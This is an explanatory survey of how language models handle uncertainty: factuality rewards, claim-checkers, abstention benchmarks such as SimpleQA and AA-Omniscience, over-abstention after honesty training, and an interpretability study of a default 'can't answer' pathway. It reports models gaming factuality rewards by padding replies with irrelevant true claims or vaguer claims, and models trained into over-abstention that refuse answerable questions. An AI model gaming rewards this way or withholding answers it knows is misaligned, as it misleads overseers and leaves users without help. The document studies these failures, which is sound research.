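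| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The comparison model's calibration error is almost exactly its share of wrong answers, because it expressed no doubt and the readers were told to rely on its text. Any reasonable expression of doubt would have reduced this error. The calibrated model's stated confidence, however, varied widely and followed its accuracy fairly closely on trivia, so it did more than hedge everything equally. Its confidence was much less reliable on biomedical questions, where readers would most need it to be accurate.

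The higher accuracy on biographies may come from vaguer claims rather than better recall. Band and colleagues attribute a similar gain after supervised fine-tuning to less specific claims, which are easier to get right. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the comparison model gave specific years and teams, several of them wrong. The calibrated model gave a 75% chance that he had been chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren", and ended with general praise for his influence. A claim-checker counts a vague true claim the same as an exact one, so a model can raise its share of correct claims by putting less information in each.

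### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Automatic checkers can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a problem they had measured in existing reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on six sets of long-answer questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. R1 also gave fewer true facts.

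They warn that a model can raise its precision by giving only one safe fact. If the reward also counts facts, the model can add true ones that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts:

S/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × W

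The first term is a slightly adjusted precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights are a and b.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
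|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, a = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, a = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the replies short. The adjusted formula may explain this, because it gives 0.5 for a single true claim but 0.95 for 20 true claims out of 20. The number of true claims did fall in the earlier supervised stage, from 23.5 to 17.5, when the model was trained on the most precise of ten samples. The precision reward made replies less relevant, and adding the detail reward reduced relevance further while improving both precision and the number of true claims. Choosing a model by those two measures alone would have selected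 the one whose replies GPT-4o rated lowest.

The main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance, but no separate reward for detail. It made half as many unsupported claims and more true ones, so it did not simply become more cautious.

### Attempts to repeat and improve on these results

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', and scored the results the same way. Almost none of the methods improved significantly on the original model. With Chen and colleagues' method, precision on biographies was 34.2%, about the same as the original model's 35.1%. The only meaningful gain was 0.017 in its F1@20 after a filter removed irrelevant claims. But Amatya and colleagues used only about a tenth of the method's original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so their result is weak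 evidence about the full method.

Another of the five, FAITH, did produce short, empty replies. It learns from short trivia answers, and its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three. Its precision on biographies was 37.4%, the highest of any model, but its recall was 2%.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) select claims before the model writes its answer. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 remove or soften any parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps. They then trained the model to produce the labels and the edited answer by itself. The table gives average F1 scores on five sets of long-answer questions.

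| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Selecting reliable steps | 69.1 | 71.8 |

The reinforcement learning row follows Chen and colleagues' approach. Llama's gain gives that approach some independent support, though Qwen gained nothing. Abstaining from whole answers looks very bad partly because F1, like overall accuracy, gives an abstention the same score as a completely wrong answer.

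Selecting steps, with further training from a larger model, made Qwen3 8B's answers 63% shorter. The labels seem to control what the model includes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The operating point depends on what share of a step's claims must be supported for the step to count as reliable. Luo and colleagues chose this threshold by testing several values. A developer could presumably raise it for medicine, but they didn't test this.

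Rewards can also favour recall too strongly. Many developers score open-ended replies against a rubric, a checklist of points that a good reply should cover. This encourages models to cover everything at length. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a precision reward that requires each part of a reply to be both correct and necessary. The replies became shorter and covered about as much of the rubric. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the replies' win rate against the original model rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from a checklist of facts and adds a general quality score and a penalty for length.

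### What claim-checkers miss

Models include irrelevant claims even when they have no incentive to pad their replies. When Amatya and colleagues removed true but irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. These are upper estimates, because people agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

A checker can also reject true claims because it doesn't find the evidence. In an audit of 300 claims, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both human annotators agreed. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. A model rewarded by such a checker could learn to avoid obscure facts even when it knows them. The extracted claims can also differ between runs, and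 two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists for fewer than half of the replies.

Omissions are harder to detect, because a reply can mislead even when every claim in it is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 responded to a question about John Estes by listing four people with that name and saying it needed more information. After filtering, the reply described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A reader looking for the American football player would have no sign that this was the wrong man.

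F1@K doesn't catch such omissions either, because any true fact counts towards the target. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a set of important facts taken from retrieved documents. This better measures whether an answer includes what a reader needs, as long as the documents contain the missing fact.

The threshold should also depend on how harmful an omission would be. Suppose a model is unsure whether a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease. If a true warning scores 1 point, a false warning scores −1 and omitting a true warning scores −8, the model should give the warning whenever it is more than 10% likely to be true. A claim about the dose in the same reply might need a threshold of 90%. A filter with one cutoff for every claim would either delete the warning or let through doses that are probably wrong.

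## Deployed models on tests that count wrong answers separately

Companies that sell language models rarely publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders can't look up the error penalty used for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But they can measure each model's resulting operating point with a test that counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, such as SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

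### Two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA

People wrote SimpleQA's questions, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows OpenAI's published results for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini as operating points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |
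| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 46% |

The newer model answered about half as many questions, and its answers were right almost twice as often. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. So the newer model's abstentions are far from random.

If the two models knew the same facts, only two of the 51 extra answers that o4-mini gave per 100 questions were right. An answer with a 4% chance of being right is worth giving only if λ is below about 0.04, so o4-mini behaved as if wrong answers carried almost no penalty. The newer model is more careful, but it does not accurately apply even a threshold of 0.5, because a model that did would be right on more than half of its answers.

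### How AA-Omniscience marks an answer

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated process revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions are meant to require expert knowledge. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

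The model being tested has no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells it to give only the answer, or to say that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't state a penalty.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigns one of four grades. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know and then suggests two names, one of them right, the reply also counts as not attempted. SimpleQA's grader marked a similar two-name reply about the Dutch goalscorer as incorrect, so the same kind of hedge can count as an abstention on one test and an error on the other.

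The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partial answers score 0. This is the error-penalized score that Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA, with λ set to 1, so the threshold for answering is 0.5. A model that is right on fewer than half of its answers gets a negative score and would score higher by abstaining on every question. In November 2025, a model that always abstained would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested, with a score of 0.

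### Why a low hallucination rate is not enough

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's overall accuracy and hallucination rate. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share it answered wrongly. The table shows this share for four models from the November 2025 results.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Index |
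|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 88% | 44% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 78% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 67% | 54% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 38% | 42% | −6 |

Answers from GPT-5 and Haiku were about equally likely to be right, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions. If GPT-5 had withheld half its answers at random, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 81% to 31% and its index would have risen to about −5, slightly above Haiku's.

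Haiku is a small model and would probably get far fewer questions right than GPT-5 if it had to answer them all. Its selective accuracy of 42% therefore suggests that it can tell some of its good answers from its bad ones, rather than abstaining at random. A model's hallucination rate helps predict what it will do when it lacks an answer, but is little help in deciding whether to believe the answers it does give.

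Haiku scores higher than GPT-5 only when λ is above about 0.83. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the index could subtract only half a point for an error, which would give GPT-5 a score of about 14 and Haiku about 5.

The hallucination rate alone can be misleading for very small models. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues published in early 2026, Qwen3.5 0.8B had a hallucination rate of 37%, well below the 50% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it got 1% of the questions right and 36% wrong, so only about 3% of its answers were correct. In September, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

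The coverage figures in the table leave out partial answers, which lower the hallucination rate just as abstentions do. The lowest attempt rate in the November results was 42%, which must be Haiku's because every other model had a hallucination rate above 42%. Haiku therefore gave partial answers to about 4% of the questions. If these count as answers, 38% of its answers were fully correct and 48% were at least partly correct.

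### Successive models in 2026

A model's index can rise because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The next table shows results for some of the leading models through the year. The last two rows use a revised set of questions. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the three figures (accuracy, hallucination rate and index), the third is calculated from the other two.

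| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% | 92% | 42% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% | 96% | 58% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 78% | 71% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 94% | 61% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 87% | 75% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 91% | 74% | 43 |
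| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | 68% | 69% | 22% | 90% | 76% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | 59% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 93% | 54 |

Google's models improved first in accuracy and then in hallucination rate. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers rose by 17 points, while the hallucination rate hardly changed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Artificial Analysis attributed Gemini 3 Pro's lead to its greater accuracy. Accuracy tends to rise with model size, but hallucination rates show no such relationship.

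Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost exactly as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro, but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. It avoided about 27 errors for each correct answer it lost. A gain in knowledge alone would have raised the number of correct answers, so the main change must have been in which answers the model gave rather than withheld.

There are two possible explanations. Gemini 3 Pro may already have assigned low confidence to most of its wrong answers and given them anyway, in which case Google only had to raise the threshold for answering. Or Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence may be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than one operating point per model. It would require a curve of selective accuracy against coverage for each model, or at least a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer every question.

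OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by contrast, answered nearly everything. In April it had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 57%, but its wrong answers put its index 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Gemini gained much more by answering less often than GPT-5.5 gained from its two extra correct answers.

Anthropic's models raised their scores mostly by becoming more accurate. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the score to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. The next models also answered more readily. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, so its accuracy must have risen too.

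In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 and also more wrong. The figures imply about 1.8 more of each per 100 questions. The index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, so the two models tied. With the drug-dosing penalty of λ = 9, both would score far below zero, and Fable 5.1 would score about 14 points lower than Fable 5 per 100 questions. A developer would have called Fable 5.1 an improvement if they judged progress by accuracy, but a step back if they judged it by the hallucination rate.

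Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. The table shows 91% because it leaves out partial answers, which are a small part of the total.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the autumn leaders

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that it had made public or that models found too easy, rewriting ambiguous ones and adding new ones. Scores fell by two points on average, so the test didn't get easier overall, although Fable 5.1's score rose by three.

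Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at first with an index of 48, but Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 54. Fable 5.1 was third at 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but wasn't among the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

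Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only when λ is below roughly 0.5, as in a pub quiz. With λ = 9, where one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones, Carbon would earn between 15 and 20 points per 100 questions, while Fable 5.1 would lose about 130. Carbon is the only model in the table that would be better than using no model in that case.

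Carbon also seems to be much better at recognising what it doesn't know than the model that Yona and colleagues simulated, at least on questions of this kind. The simulated model had to discard 52% of its valid answers to cut its error rate to 5%. If Carbon would get 68% of questions right when made to answer everything, which would match the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, it would be withholding about 14% of its valid answers while cutting its error rate from 32% to 7%. Even if it could get 80% right, it would be withholding only about a quarter of its valid answers.

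Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If that comparison included Fable 5.1, Astra got at least 68% of the questions right and no more than about 19% wrong, so at least 78% of its answers were correct. Astra improves greatly on GPT-5.5, but it still answers most of the questions it can't get right, whereas Carbon abstains on most of the questions that it can't get right.

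### A ranking that can penalise correct answers

Artificial Analysis's best-known ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". Unlike most benchmarks, the index therefore gives developers some reason to care about abstention. But the split has a strange effect if non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate.

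A model close to Fable 5.1 might give 67 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and abstain 9 times. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 33 questions it didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, which is 24/33, or about 73%. If the model then correctly answers one of the questions on which it used to abstain, the rate rises to 24/32, or 75%, although the model makes no new errors.

The extra correct answer raises the Intelligence Index by 0.10 points through accuracy and lowers it by about 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the total falls slightly. A wrong answer in place of the abstention would lower the index by about 0.15 points. The model would therefore score higher by abstaining, even if it were certain of the answer.

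For a model with 40 correct answers, 36 wrong answers and 24 abstentions, the same weights imply a λ of about 1.7 and a threshold of about 0.63. The implied threshold therefore depends on the model's existing knowledge, which is hard to justify. The effect on any model's rank is tiny, but the Omniscience Index avoids the problem because, on a 100-question test, a correct answer always adds one point and an error subtracts one.

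### The same model at different effort levels

Users of many models can choose how long the model reasons before answering, which can change the operating point. The results below come from Jackson and colleagues' early 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No reasoning | 29% | 64% | 93% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | High | 38% | 32% | 70% | 54% |
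| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 38% | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44% | 45% | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 22% | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 24% | 41% | 65% | 37% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.1 recalled more facts and withheld many more of its wrong answers. For the other two models, raising reasoning effort above medium increased coverage but did not make the answers more reliable. GPT-5 mini gave ten more answers per 100 questions at high effort than at medium, and fewer than two of those ten were correct.

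Perhaps a model that reasons for longer is more likely to find an answer that looks plausible and give it. Whatever the cause, a user who raises the effort setting to get a better answer may also be lowering the model's threshold for answering without knowing it. Comparisons between models are also less certain, because the gap between two settings of one model can be as large as the gap between two models.

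The smaller OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience as on SimpleQA. At high effort, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5 mini each got about 24% of the questions right, but o4-mini got 60% wrong and GPT-5 mini 41%. The gap in wrong answers was smaller than on SimpleQA, partly because o4-mini answered only about 85% of the questions. The prompt encouraged it to admit ignorance, which may be why it left the rest unanswered.

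### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI says that "errors are worse than abstentions" and describes abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's core values. It also says that under its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

The test results don't fit this policy well. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5.5, released after OpenAI had published these statements, did so on 86%. Both models had a prompt telling them that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59%, which is closer to the policy, but it still usually guesses when it doesn't know.

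The test may exaggerate the mismatch because it requires the answer alone, which discourages a model from writing "I think it's 24.8, but check a reference table". In ordinary conversation, the same model might hedge many of these answers, which would be consistent with the Model Spec. A fairer test of the policy would let models hedge and then check whether the hedged answers are wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

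The bigger problem is that ranking errors below abstentions doesn't determine a threshold for answering. The ranking holds for any λ above zero. If λ is 0.01, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being right, and o4-mini's guesses on SimpleQA would be consistent with the statement. To turn the policy into a threshold, OpenAI would have to say how much worse an error is, and probably give different values for different uses.

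Artificial Analysis takes a firmer position on facts. In the article that launched its test, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up factual information, but that in other work, such as writing new software features, it is useful for a model to make attempts that might fail. A program that doesn't run is usually easy to notice, but a wrong heating value for coal coke looks like a right one. This is a good reason for a higher threshold on factual questions. But "never" would imply an unlimited penalty for wrong answers, and their index lets a model break even by guessing correctly half the time.

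### Health and law questions

AA-Omniscience could help show whether models are more careful when errors matter more, because its prompts name the subject of each question. A model that adjusted its threshold for answering to the usual stakes in each subject would abstain more on health questions than on equally difficult software questions.

Jackson and colleagues compare subjects by the index. In November 2025, Grok 4 led in health and science, Claude 4.1 Opus in law, software engineering and the humanities, and GPT-5.1 in business. The index doesn't show whether a model leads in health, for example, because it knows more medicine or because it abstains more when unsure. To tell which, we would need each model's coverage and selective accuracy in each subject, and preferably its accuracy when it had to answer every question.

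These rankings show that a model's overall score is a poor guide to any one subject. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, placed seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital or a law firm would need to measure the operating point on its own kind of question. The 600 questions that Artificial Analysis released are too few for this. Jackson and colleagues warn that results on them for individual subjects aren't reliable.

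### Search and other differences from everyday use

In these comparisons, the models can't look anything up on either test, while many commercial assistants can search the web. OpenAI notes that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, which it calls a simplistic test. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters when a model can search. They give the example of a model that has never heard of the Model Context Protocol. When asked about "MCP", it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

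Search also changes the right threshold for answering from memory. If a search earns an average score of s, the model should answer from memory only when

q > (λ + s) / (1 + λ)

where q is the probability that its remembered answer is right. With λ = 1, a search that would earn 0.6 on average raises the threshold for answering from memory from 0.5 to 0.8. A model that recognises its gaps is therefore more useful with a search engine than its closed-book score suggests, as long as it searches when unsure. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about Claude 4.5 Haiku, which they recommend for work with tools despite its limited knowledge.

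The difficulty of the questions limits how far the percentages apply to other questions. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard. This selection probably favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. GPT-5's selective accuracy of 44% doesn't mean that most of its answers to ordinary questions are wrong, and its threshold for answering could be reasonable on easier questions. The questions are all in English. GPT-5 wrote them, which could give OpenAI's models a slight advantage.

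Some results combine answers from more than one model. Anthropic's service passes certain requests from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, and Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The operating point in the table therefore describes the service customers use, which is useful to them but harder to use as evidence about how Anthropic trained Fable 5.

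## Knowledge that models hold but do not give

Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer to about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions, and its operating point doesn't show how many of those it could have answered correctly. To find out, researchers have to make a model answer the questions it declined, or look for the answers inside it.

### Asking again without the option to abstain

The simplest way to measure what a model knows but doesn't say is to run the same test twice. In the second run the model has to answer every question, and the researcher counts how often it is right on the questions it declined in the first run. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, which the researcher has to subtract.

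In an invented example, a model declines 400 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Made to answer those 400, it gets 160 right, or 40%. Suppose it either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If k is the share of the declined questions it knows, f is its accuracy when made to answer, and g is the chance that a guess is right, then

f = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (f − g) / (1 − g)

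With f = 0.4 and g = 0.25, k is 0.2. The model knew 80 of the answers it withheld and guessed another 80 correctly. But the estimate depends heavily on g. If the model could rule out one wrong option on every question it didn't know, a guess would be right a third of the time, and the estimate would fall to 40 known answers.

Withholding known answers can be the better choice. If the model can't tell the 80 answers it knows from the other 320, giving all 400 adds 160 right answers and 240 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if the error penalty λ is below about 0.67.

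Asking each question many times gives more information, because an answer the model has learned should recur while a random guess varies. A consistently correct answer can still be luck, though. A model that always guesses "London" for the birthplace of a British person will be right every time about some people whose birthplaces it never learned.

Counting a question as known whenever any attempt succeeds is far too generous. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, ten independent guesses include at least one right answer 40% of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models. On average, at least one sample was right for 44% of the questions, but only 21% were answered correctly when the model always chose the most probable next token. Although the researchers picked facts that are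 hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label, they suggest that guessing could explain many of the extra right answers.

### Over-abstention after training to say "I don't know"

The first researchers to teach models to abstain gave limited attention to the answers the models stopped giving. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then fine-tuned it on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Because the label depended on a single attempt, the model was also trained to express certainty about lucky guesses and doubt about things it knew but had got wrong that once.

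Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the questions that the trained model answered, which leaves out any right answers it withheld. Average precision, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the training improved discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the threshold for answering was sensible. R-Tuning has remained popular, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that answer using retrieved documents.

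Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured the loss directly by comparing each model's answers before and after training. Take the questions that the model answered correctly before training, and let C be the number it still gets right, W the number it now gets wrong and D the number it now declines. The over-conservativeness score is

D / (C + W + D)

Their prudence score looks at the questions that the model got right neither before nor after training, and gives the share it declines afterwards.

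"Alignment for Honesty" trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 trivia questions, after sampling ten answers to each. One method taught the model to say "I don't know" only when all ten answers were wrong. Another also added a statement of confidence to the answers it kept. A third made every sample a training example and replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", so a question the model got right seven times in ten appeared seven times with an answer and three times with an abstention. The table compares these methods with telling the model that it could abstain. The second test, Non-AmbigQA, contains questions people typed into Google.

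| Method | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, Non-AmbigQA | Prudence, Non-AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 33.8% | 5.0% | 19.8% |
| Abstain if all ten were wrong | 9.9% | 47.7% | 9.8% | 31.0% |
| The same, with words of confidence | 10.7% | 58.9% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Every sample as an example | 15.9% | 67.7% | 24.4% | 64.7% |

On TriviaQA, the first training method beat the prompt on both measures, so it made the model both more cautious and better at choosing which questions to decline.

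After training, the model in the last row withheld about 12 right answers per 100 questions on both tests. Its over-conservativeness score was 15.9% on TriviaQA and 24.4% on Non-AmbigQA because, before training, it got 74% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 50% of the Non-AmbigQA questions. Withholding answers avoided at most 18 errors per 100 questions on TriviaQA and at most 33 on Non-AmbigQA, so the trade-off was probably better on Non-AmbigQA, despite the higher score.

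The score counts every question the model answered correctly before training as known, even if the answer was a lucky guess. It also counts a reply as declining if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with", even when the right answer follows. Yang and colleagues therefore added 1,000 questions that the model was very likely to know and had answered correctly before training. The trained versions declined to answer between 3.6% and 9.4% of these. Lucky guesses can't explain much of that, so the training made the model withhold some things it knew.

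More recent work often uses a simpler measure. Liang and colleagues report a "False-Unknown rate", the share of answerable questions on which a model says "I don't know". This measure needs no second run, but it doesn't separate questions whose answers the model knows from those whose answers it doesn't.

Reinforcement learning can also make over-abstention hard to undo. Bottman and Oblomkov describe KARL, a 2026 method whose developers found that a fixed ternary reward locked in abstentions from early in training. KARL lets the model explore first and calibrates abstention in a later stage.

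### A high threshold or a reaction to the wording

A model can fail to give many correct answers because its threshold for answering is too high, or because the form of a question makes it abstain regardless of whether it could answer correctly. Both causes produce a high over-abstention rate, but they need different remedies.

Suppose a model is asked 300 questions in three equal groups and declines to answer 200 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show which questions it would decline in each case.

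| Chance of being right when made to answer | Declined with a threshold of 0.9 | Declined because of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 67 |
| 70% | 100 | 67 |
| 30% | 100 | 66 |
| Right answers withheld | 100 | about 130 |

If a model declines questions because its threshold is high, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5, and the model will give 70 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. A model that declines because of how questions are worded has no threshold to lower. It declines questions it is nearly sure to get right as often as ones it would probably get wrong, so the developer has to change the training examples.

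A good way to tell these apart is to change the form of a question without changing what the model needs to know. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) did this with small models trained to imitate larger ones. Some of the training data consisted of matched pairs of questions. One question in each pair was ambiguous, and its correct option was "unknown". The other supplied the missing information and had an ordinary answer. The models learned to choose the abstention option whenever a question offered one, although the pairs should have taught them to notice missing information.

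One study tested models on 2,376 easy science questions, with and without an added option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct. The models could still answer the questions, so they were clearly choosing this option because it was offered, not because they were in doubt. Abstention training isn't the only cause, since the two smallest models chose the option on up to 93% of questions before any further training. A multiple-choice test that offers "I don't know" can therefore greatly exaggerate how often a small model is unsure.

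If a model has learned to abstain based on the type of question, its abstentions shouldn't carry over well to other types. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention taught by fine-tuning often fails to generalise across subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. Yang and colleagues found better transfer, though this was from trivia to other short factual questions. By contrast, the fine-tuned model in the TruthRL experiments abstained far too often on grade-school mathematics.

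Training can also teach a model to abstain for the right reasons. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) tested whether models object when the evidence for a claim is inadequate. One version objected in all 40 tests with flawed evidence and named the flaw, such as a survey that ignored non-response. It wrongly refused only 3 of 281 sound claims. Another version objected to the flawed evidence in 5% of tests but refused 91% of the sound claims. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise when it has no basis for a claim.

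### A default of not answering

Looking inside a model can help explain why it abstains. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

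"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a "can't answer" pathway that is active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people and known answers suppress this pathway, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the pathway stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

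This arrangement can fail in two ways. The first is that a familiar name can switch off the default even though the model lacks the particular fact, so it invents one. This happened without any intervention when someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model recognised the name and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write.

The opposite failure would happen when a model has learned the fact but barely recognises the name. The default would stay on, so the model would answer "I don't know". The evidence for this is weaker. Suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes made the model express uncertainty about Michael Jordan, but activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline to answer.

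If the account is right, the model decides whether to answer partly by how familiar the subject is, when it should use the probability that the particular answer is correct, as Chow's rule does. The two usually go together, but a model can be familiar with a famous person and still be unlikely to answer an obscure question about them correctly, and it can know the one well-documented fact about an obscure person. Making the default of not answering easier to switch off would lead the model to give more of those well-documented facts, but also to invent more answers to obscure questions about famous people.

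Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools themselves may produce some of what it finds. The interventions also had to be quite strong. They show that these features can control whether the model answers, but not that the features explain most cases where it declines to answer without intervention.

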